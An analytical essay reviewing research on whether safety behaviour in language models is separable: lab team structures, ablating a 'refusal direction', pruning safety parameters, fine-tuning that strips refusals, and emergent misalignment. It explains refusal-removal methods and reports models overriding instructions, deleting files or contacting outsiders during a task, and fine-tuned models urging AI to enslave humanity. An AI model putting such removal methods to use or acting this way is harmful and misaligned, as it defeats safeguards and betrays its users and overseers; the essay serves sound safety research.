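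OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use for misbehavior by the model and misuse by people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists this monitoring alongside refusal training and other protections against misuse. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behavior and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

### Tests before release

Companies most deliberately separate people when testing models, by keeping testers apart from developers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model development team runs to inform release decisions. The testers share their general findings to help the developers fix problems, but they withhold the test prompts because a model trained on them could pass without being any safer.

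OpenAI keeps its tests apart from training in other ways. It finished two of Astra's alignment tests only after training had ended. It used automated attackers, which are models that write prompts meant to trick another model, both to test Astra against jailbreaks and to produce training data. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers used in training, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed test set from an attacker it had kept out of training. As far as we can tell, the company separates training and test material but does not assign them to separate people.

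Outside testers come in at the very end. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Apollo cautioned that low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way, because the test was so short and the model often suspected it was being tested. At that stage, testers can advise against a release or ask for another safeguard, but they have little influence on pretraining.

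When a model fails a test late in development, the lab can still change the model, and it can use the same test earlier on the next one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before it restored limited access. For Astra, it required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before any staff could use it.

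At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group has a role in deciding how to act on test results, which is separate from running the tests. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that the company had placed all safety governance under this committee around the time that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an earlier head of Preparedness, left that post. Agarwal chaired the committee at the time and left the company in July 2026.

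### Do the teams match the stages?

The table lists the main cases. If a developer has not named a team, the second column gives whatever is known about who does the work.

| Developer | Team | Safety work | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not named | Filters training text and changes its mix | Pretraining |
| OpenAI | Safety systems, under research since July 2026 | Rewards for following safety rules | Post-training |
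| OpenAI | Model Behavior, in Post Training since 2025 | Personality | Post-training |
| OpenAI | Preparedness, now split by subject | Tests for catastrophic capabilities | Before release |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | Filters and conditional pretraining | Pretraining |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety (as of 2024) | Safety training | Post-training |
| Google DeepMind | A group outside model development | Assurance evaluations | Before release |
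| Anthropic | Safeguards, with fine-tuning teams | Responses to difficult requests | Post-training |
| Anthropic | Safeguards | Policy tests and classifiers | Before and after release |
| Ai2 | Team Olmo | Examples of refusals | Post-training |
| DeepSeek | No safety team named | Rewards for harmless answers | Post-training, last steps |
| DeepSeek | No safety team named | Keyword list and review by a second model | Outside the model |

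The three largest developers have all had safety teams with their own names and leaders, so the first step in the argument holds for them. But safety work is less separate from other work than critics suggest, and at OpenAI it has been less separate since July 2026 than it was before.

Team boundaries match stage boundaries best at the end of the process, where Google deliberately keeps its assurance testers as a separate group with their own stage. They match poorly in post-training. At least three OpenAI groups have worked on post-training, and one of them trains coding skills along with factuality. Anthropic's Safeguards team works at several points and shares post-training with the fine-tuning teams. These companies don't describe the one-team-per-stage structure we would expect if Conway's law applied neatly.

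Pretraining is the hardest stage to judge. OpenAI and Google both do safety work there, so not all safety work happens at the end. But neither company discloses how much text it removes or adds for safety reasons, or who decides. Their descriptions would fit a filter that removes one document in a million as well as one that removes whole subjects. The critics could still be right that most safety behavior comes late, since all the developers in the table who describe how they teach refusals do that teaching in post-training.

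Ai2 and DeepSeek also complicate the critics' argument, because neither presents a separate safety team, yet both teach refusals late. DeepSeek saves its harmlessness rewards for the last 400 steps because it had found that longer training on rewards of this kind taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of giving better answers. A company with a fully merged team would have run into the same problem.

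## Is refusal a separate part inside a trained model?

Even when safety training comes as late as DeepSeek's, the refusals it produces might be spread across the whole network, or they might depend on a small part that someone with access to the parameters could remove. The third link in the critics' argument, that safety behavior is separable, requires something like the second possibility.

Researchers have looked for a separate refusal part mainly in the model's activations. An activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Activations for texts that share a trait, such as a cheerful tone, often lie to one side of those for other texts. The line from one group to the other is a direction.

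### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations over each set. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

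r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

To ablate it, they scaled r to a length of 1, written r̂, and subtracted from every activation x its projection on r̂, which is the part of x that lies along that direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. After the subtraction, every activation has a value of zero along r̂, so later layers can't use that direction to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers also tried the opposite, adding r to the activations for harmless requests, which moves them to where activations for harmful requests usually lie.

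Both interventions worked. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the three Qwen models tested answered 7% to 10% before ablation and 78% to 84% afterward. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. The ablation can also be made permanent by editing a model's parameters, which cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

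After ablation, Llama-2 models answered fewer harmful requests when they ran with their developer's default safety instructions. The largest model answered 4.4% of the requests with those instructions and 62.9% without them. This difference suggests that ablation did not remove everything that can lead the model to decline.

The models' other abilities barely changed. Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school math. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

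By these tests, refusal was separable, or very nearly so, in all 13 models. The result is this clean partly because the researchers computed many candidate directions in each model and kept the one that changed refusal the most while disturbing other behavior the least. Still, nothing guaranteed that every model would have such a direction, and the paper presents its finding as an existence proof. It also warns that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and that larger or proprietary models might be different.

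### Why it matters whether refusal is concentrated

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 1) while harmless ones averaged (2, 1). The difference r is (3, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0), and ablation sets the first number to zero. Both groups end up at (0, 1), so the rest of the model receives the same input for both. The second number, which might carry something useful like the language of the request, doesn't change. Adding r to the harmless requests instead would move them to (5, 1), where the harmful ones were.

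Now suppose there are two kinds of harmful request, say about weapons at (5, 1) and about fraud at (2, 4), with harmless requests still at (2, 1). The harmful requests average (3.5, 2.5), so the difference is (1.5, 1.5), which points diagonally between the two kinds. Ablating it gives:

| Requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Fraud | (2, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

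All three groups are still apart. Each harmful group started 3 units from the harmless one and is now about 2.1 units away, so later layers could still use the difference to produce a refusal. Removing that difference would take another ablation, which would erase the whole activation here because it has only two numbers. Activations in real models have many more. In the small model that Labunets studied, each has 2,048 numbers, so removing a few directions needn't do much damage.

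Labunets measures this kind of concentration with stable rank. For the example, we take each harmful group's offset from the harmless average, square the entries, add them, and divide by the squared strength of the strongest single direction. With one harmful group at an offset of (3, 0), the stable rank is 9/9 = 1. With two groups at (3, 0) and (0, 3), it is 18/9 = 2. The closer a model's stable rank is to 1, the more an attacker can achieve by ablating a single direction.

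### More than one direction

Later studies found that refusal in real models is usually somewhere between these two examples. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 for whole regions of directions that control refusal. In every model it found cones with up to five dimensions, meaning that up to five perpendicular directions controlled refusal, as did any mixture of them with positive weights. But having several such directions doesn't make refusal harder to remove, because using any one of them is enough.

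A better test counts the directions someone has to remove before a model stops refusing. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ran this test on four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of models that reason at length before answering. The table gives the attack success rate on harmful requests with no jailbreak.

| Parameters | Unchanged | One removed | Three removed | Five removed |
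|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| 4 billion | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction caused most of the loss of refusals in the smallest model but had almost no effect in the largest. Removing the simple difference between averages was no more effective, with non-refusal rates of 7% at 8 billion parameters and 6% at 14 billion. As a control, Winninger also removed random directions. The two larger models refused exactly as before, even with ten random directions removed, but the smallest model's non-refusal rate rose from 22% to 45%. Some of the smallest model's lost refusals may therefore be due to general disruption of the model.

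The 14-billion-parameter model may have kept refusing because its refusals are more spread out, or because the method missed the directions that mattered. Winninger didn't have enough computing power to try the most computationally demanding alternative on it. Size can't be the whole explanation, since removing one direction was enough for Arditi and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which came from an earlier generation. The scores are also rough. Winninger asks how to grade a model that agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then gives soap as the main ingredient.

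Models refuse not only requests for help with crimes, but also questions that are missing information or that ask for something a text model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values in Gemma were between 0.4 and 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

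In the two-number example, the directions from the harmless group to the weapons and fraud groups were at right angles, and ablating their average left each group at 71% of its original distance from the harmless group. If the cosine similarity between the two directions were 0.5, ablation would leave 50%. Partly shared directions therefore make refusal easier to remove with a single ablation, but some of the distance remains.

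Joad and colleagues found much the same in practice. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed 81% of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, 87% of Qwen's and 70% of Llama's. Directions computed from a single kind mostly did far worse on the same requests, and none removed more than about 14% in Gemma. The researchers then broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core that many kinds of refusal share, along with many others that appear in only one or a few kinds, such as a feature for legal disclaimers.

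In another of the paper's tests, ablating a direction computed from safety refusals alone nearly eliminated that kind of refusal, but models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The near-elimination of safety refusals is hard to reconcile with the low single-kind figures, though both tests support the idea that refusal has a shared core with other parts around it.

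Removing part of the refusal direction can also change how a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the direction in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into components and ablated them separately. It reports that the model originally answered every harmful request in one test with a formal "I cannot". After one component was ablated, 75% of its answers were still formal refusals, 15% changed the subject or reframed the request, and 10% did neither. A test that only checks for phrases like "I cannot" would count the deflections as successful attacks.

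### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

If the refusal direction represented harm itself, ablating it should leave a model unable to recognize a harmful request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and again after the fixed formatting that a chat system adds before the model replies. They paid special attention to the model's mistakes, both harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused.

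At the end of the request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmful request that the model went on to answer still lay near other harmful requests. After the formatting that follows the request, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse or answer, so the same request now lay near those it would answer. A model appears able to represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

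Grouping alone can't settle this, because the model might have misjudged the requests it got wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce opposite answers. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse without the added question.

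*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. This is compatible with the variety that Joad and colleagues found among 11 kinds of refusal, since many of those kinds had nothing to do with harm.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal signal of harmfulness stayed largely the same. They built a detector that uses this signal. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of the harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. An attacker who ablates refusal seems to remove a late step between recognizing harm and declining to help.

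### The search for a safety region

If safety were a part of the model in the ordinary sense, we would expect it to occupy a particular set of parameters, not just to show up in the activations. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a set in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each parameter on its importance to refusing harmful requests and on its importance to following ordinary instructions, then selected those that ranked high on the first but not the second.

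About 3% of the parameters qualified. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while the models' average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell only slightly. This is the strongest evidence that safety depends on its own set of parameters, though the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked the usual refusal phrases. Keeping these parameters fixed also offered little protection against later fine-tuning, which the researchers think may create new pathways around the original ones.

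Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the aligned model's to get the change made by alignment training, then found the main directions of this change. If safety were located in these directions, they should matter more for harmful behavior than for useful skills.

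Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on math problems and, separately, on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main alignment directions. This part was unusually effective both at improving math and at making a model harmful. In another experiment, they mixed harmful examples into the math training at a rate of one in five, which raised the largest Qwen model's math score from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. When they tried to undo the harm by filtering out the main alignment directions, they also lost the gain in math.

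They next compared the updates using a measure that is 0 when two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The largest overlap was between the changes from useful and harmful training. This might be surprising, since alignment training roughly undoes harmful training and so could be expected to overlap with it most. Activations were no more clearly separated. Those for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for math problems.

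In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers find the same safety region when they search with different examples. They ran each of four published search methods, including Wei and colleagues', on ten sets of harmful requests. For each method, they divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. A score of 1 would mean that all ten regions were the same.

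The scores mostly fell between 0.28 and 0.72. When Li and colleagues left out parameters that also mattered for ordinary requests, as Wei and colleagues had done to arrive at their 3%, the scores for that approach dropped to between 0.15 and 0.37. They couldn't reproduce one of the other methods' results. The regions also depended on the topic of the examples. For Wei and colleagues' approach, sets of requests on similar kinds of harm gave more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77.

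These scores are low for a supposedly fixed part of the model, but far above chance. If each of ten searches had picked 1% of the parameters at random, practically none would have turned up in all ten. The result fits a modest set of parameters common to all the searches, plus others that vary with the examples, which is similar to what Joad and colleagues found in the activations. Li and colleagues say that they tested how consistent the methods are, and that a safety region might still exist even if nobody can draw its boundaries exactly.

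### Easy to switch off without being a distinct part

Ponkshe and colleagues' results are compatible with the existence of a refusal direction, even though they can seem to refute it. For example, in a model with 2,048-dimensional activations, harmful and harmless requests could produce activations that vary in the same way along 2,047 dimensions and differ on average only along the last one. The dominant directions in the two groups would then overlap almost completely, but ablating the last dimension would still stop the model from refusing.

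Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that many chat models recognize harm and refuse requests through partly separate processes. Recognizing harm depends on a broad understanding of language and the world, which the model also uses for its other work, so safety can't be removed as a unit. The step from recognition to refusal is much narrower. Disabling it could stop refusals while the model still recognizes harm, just as cutting the wire between a building's smoke detectors and its alarm bell silences the bell while the detectors still work.

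For the critics' third link, this means that refusal is separable in many open models, but the wider set of abilities behind safe behavior probably isn't. This also doesn't show that a separate training stage made refusal separable. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and others, who found that base models already refuse a fair number of requests and that refusal directions taken from chat models also work in base models. Safety training may therefore strengthen something the model already learned in pretraining.

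### What else changes when refusal goes

Most ablation studies check for side effects with tests of math and general knowledge. A model could pass these tests and still behave differently in situations that call for judgment. In *ToolAlignBench*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested one such situation by asking models to summarize a company's confidential documents and record them in an internal log. In 64 of the 128 scenarios, the documents contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as a financial company deleting its transaction records. The models could also send emails and export, alter or delete files, though the job didn't require it.

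The researchers compared four open models with versions that no longer had their refusal training. The table covers only the scenarios with wrongdoing. "Contacted outsiders" means the model wrote to someone like a regulator or journalist, and "any override" also includes cases where it exported, changed or deleted files.

| Model | Contacted outsiders: original | Contacted outsiders: refusal removed | Any override: original | Any override: refusal removed |
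|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 43.4% | 6.9% | 57.8% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 27.5% | 0.3% | 84.1% | 65.3% |
| Llama 8B | 17.5% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-Coder 32B | 7.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 64.1% |

With refusal removed, whistleblowing fell to 0.3% in Mistral (one run out of 320) and dropped steeply in Gemma, but it hardly changed in Llama. Gemma and Mistral also overrode their instructions less often, while Llama and Qwen-Coder did so more often. People can reasonably disagree about whether an AI system should report its user's employer to a regulator, so a drop in whistleblowing isn't plainly a loss of safety. But it is a large change in a behavior other than refusal.

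The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ablation, because the altered versions of Mistral and Llama come from a series whose makers rely on fine-tuning, which could have changed much else about them. Some of Llama's figures also differ between the paper's text and its tables. Gemma and Qwen-Coder are therefore better evidence, and only Gemma shows a large effect on whistleblowing. Even one such case is a reason to doubt that steady math and general knowledge scores mean that "the rest of the model" works as before.

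### Training that spreads refusal out

If refusal is easy to remove because it is concentrated, developers might protect it by spreading it out. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried this by changing what a refusal looks like, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. ("Abliteration" is a nickname for removing refusal by ablation.) An ordinary refusal is short and nearly always the same. Their extended version gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines and explains the ethical reasons. For instance, a model asked how to fake an email's sender would describe what email spoofing is before refusing to teach it.

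They fine-tuned three small chat models on 4,289 harmful requests with extended refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Then they ablated the refusal direction in both the original and retrained models. The table shows how many of 550 harmful questions each model still refused, and how the retrained models scored on a general knowledge test.

| Model | Original, after ablation | Retrained, after ablation | Knowledge score of retrained model, before and after ablation |
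|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

Retraining lowered general knowledge scores by about one point. Ablation then did more damage to the retrained models than to the originals. All of the original models' answers stayed coherent after ablation, but only 89.1% of the retrained Llama-2's did. This helps defenders, because an attacker who removes refusal now also makes the model somewhat less useful. In terms of the third link in the critics' argument, refusal had become less separable.

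Measurements inside the models match the two-number example. In the smallest original Qwen model, ablation shrank the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38%. In the retrained version, it shrank the distance by only 13%, so the two groups remained far enough apart for the model to keep refusing.

Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, which leaves an important gap in the experiment. Removing one direction also failed to stop Winninger's 8-billion-parameter Qwen from refusing, but removing three succeeded. Spreading refusal over more directions may therefore increase the number an attacker has to find without making the attack infeasible. Labunets' method of varying the opening words of refusals works on the same principle and was also tested against the removal of a single direction.

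*HARC* (2026) builds on the finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal as separate directions. It fine-tunes a model to couple the two, both while the model processes the request and while it writes the answer. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of general ability. If the coupling also holds up under ablation, an attacker might have to disrupt the model's recognition of harm to stop it from refusing.

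All of these defenses fine-tune a model that somebody else has already trained, so a separate safety team could use any of them. Giving safety its own stage at the end of training therefore doesn't have to leave refusal concentrated in one direction.

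## How easily does further training remove safety behavior?

Removing refusal by ablation requires first finding the direction or parameters that refusal depends on. Fine-tuning doesn't require this search, because the training itself determines which parameters change. Some people fine-tune a model to get rid of its refusals, but refusals can also weaken as a side effect when a company only wants a better customer service assistant.

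Accidental loss of safety behavior is a better test of the critics' claim than deliberate removal. An attacker with full access and enough computing power can retrain a model to do many things its developer didn't want, so a successful attack is only weak evidence that the developer attached safety badly. The critics have a much better case if safety behavior fades when nobody is trying to remove it and the model's other abilities remain intact.

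### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both deliberate and accidental removal of safety behavior. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service, and Llama-2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. To test deliberate removal, they fine-tuned each model on 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. To test accidental removal, they used public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers received a 5 before and after fine-tuning.

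| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Ordinary instructions, first collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions, second collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each test used different standing instructions to the model.)

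Removing GPT-3.5's safety behavior by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Llama required only five parameter updates. By contrast, developers use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. Qi and colleagues concluded from this difference that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes".

Accidental loss was smaller, but GPT-3.5 still got the worst possible rating on nearly a third of its answers after training meant only to make it more helpful. Answers about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got worse more consistently than others, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those subjects less well. Mixing 500 examples of safe behavior into the first collection lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but the model was still much less safe than before the further training, and mixing in 1,000 did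 no better.

### Deliberate removal from newer models

Three years later, deliberate removal of safety behavior still works on every open-weight model in the broadest test so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. For each kind of tampering, it searched for the most damaging version, but counted it only if the model's score on a knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth.

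All 21 models scored at least 0.74 under the worst tampering, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. In smaller trials, models with more parameters were no more resistant. Those with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93 after malicious fine-tuning, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

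When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost knowledge and looked only for the most harmful answers, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The limit matters for separability because careless fine-tuning can badly damage a model while removing its refusals. But an attacker who checks for damage and picks a gentler version can usually avoid this.

The 21 models also included base models, which hadn't had any post-training. After malicious fine-tuning, the base and chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were almost equally harmful, with averages between 0.82 and 0.85 for those without special defenses. Any safety training the chat models had received had almost no remaining effect. Smaller base and chat models differed somewhat, but in opposite directions in the Qwen and Llama families.

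When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, it assumed that attackers would succeed in removing the model's safety behavior. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing how often a released model refuses has a key flaw, since determined attackers won't use it as released. They took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. Their training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's scores on tests of general ability. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

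The resulting models did worse overall than OpenAI's o3 on the company's internal tests, and about as well as o3 on outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model's capabilities a serious danger. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the altered gpt-oss hadn't reached High either. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

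OpenAI therefore based its case for release on what the model couldn't do, and gave no weight to its refusals in the worst case. This was a major concession to the critics, since OpenAI had trained those refusals with its latest methods. The argument works only while open models remain below a dangerous level of capability. A developer with a more capable model would need safeguards that withstand further training, or would have to keep the parameters private.

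### Accidental loss in newer models

The evidence on accidental removal is more mixed. Hossain and colleagues included harmless fine-tuning among their nine tests, and it raised the harmfulness of the chat version of Llama 3 8B to an average of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious fine-tuning. But they again searched for the settings that did the most damage, so a developer who fine-tunes a model once with sensible settings should usually end up with a less harmful model than theirs.

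*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports one such case. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on 400 harmless conversations barely changed its score on a similar scale, from 0.11 to 0.12.

At the other extreme, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the attack success rate from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers chose recordings that resembled harmful ones in the models' internal representations, so the result doesn't represent what would typically happen by accident. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier text experiments in which the choice of harmless examples also made a big difference.

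A developer therefore can't tell in advance whether fine-tuning on harmless data will remove almost none of a model's safety behavior or most of it. I think this is where separate teams could do real damage. If a product team fine-tunes a model after the safety team has finished, the model may lose some of its refusals without anyone intending it, and the safety team won't find out unless someone repeats the tests. A merged team could make the same mistake, though it would have fewer handoffs where this could happen.

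### Why a little training is enough

The simplest explanation is that safety training changes a model's parameters only slightly, so a slight change can undo it. The model's final parameters are P + s + f, where P is the result of pretraining, s is the change made by safety training, and f is the change made by later fine-tuning. If s is small, a small f in the opposite direction can cancel it. Both changes are tiny compared with P, so the model can still do chemistry and write code.

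This explains why so few harmful examples are enough, since they push directly against s, but not why cooking tips and homework help should push against s at all. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might lose what it learned in earlier training, or that training it to be helpful makes it more likely to help with anything. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposals. One is that safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, in which case a model that learns to begin every answer helpfully has lost most of its protection.

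Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general account. They treat a model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a model compresses a huge body of pretraining text and a small body of alignment text, and someone then adds a little text of a third kind. The model now fits both of the original bodies slightly worse. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage to each is inversely proportional to its size:

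(size of pretraining data) × (loss of fit to it) ≈ (size of alignment data) × (loss of fit to it)

If a model was trained on 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, further training worsens its fit to the alignment text roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring does nearly all the stretching. They call the tendency to return to pretraining behavior "elasticity".

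They tested the idea in two ways. First, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots to answer like earlier ones and vice versa. Going backward was easier, with lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721). Second, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers started out safest, but they lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

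The same rebound appeared when models were trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. This behavior did not come from a separate safety team, so the result favors the rival explanation that any behavior a model learns late and from little data is easy to undo.

The theory treats the model as compressing all the text together, so the outcome depends on the amount of each kind of text and not on the order. Taken literally, this means that safety behavior learned from a small amount of text would be just as easy to remove if a company mixed that text into pretraining, which the critics may not like. Real models do learn in order, though, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test elasticity across a model's whole training. Their mathematics also relies on an assumption about how the text is distributed that nobody has checked closely.

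### When narrow training changes everything

So far, fine-tuning looks like a crude version of ablation that removes refusals and leaves the rest of the model's behavior intact. But it can also cause misaligned behavior unrelated to the training task, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in February 2025 and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model might say that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave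 violent advice in response to other questions.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the loss of refusals, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. These models behave badly in response to ordinary questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment that suggests the code itself wasn't the cause. When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The models seem to have generalized the bad intent that the first set of examples implied.

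Good conduct was fragile, because a modest amount of training on a single task damaged it. It wasn't separable from the behavior that the training targeted, because the damage spread beyond that task. The assistant's character changed, whereas if safety were a separate part of the model, training on code should have either left it intact or removed it, leaving a model that answered harmful requests and otherwise behaved as before.

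In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the course of training to look for a model that learned its narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no convincing example. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a possible reason from Soligo and others, who argue that training arrives at a broad change in behavior more easily than a narrow one.

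In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning that made them misaligned. Fine-tuning had strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening single features in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that a small set of directions present before fine-tuning carried the broad misalignment. Blocking those directions during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%.

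A broad pattern of behavior may therefore depend on a few directions, much as refusal does. But these directions seem to represent a kind of character that the model learned from pretraining text, and changing them affects its behavior everywhere, so it is hard to see them as a safety component that a separate team installed. They also don't fit easily with elasticity, since a model whose answers call for enslaving humanity hasn't just returned to the average of its pretraining text.

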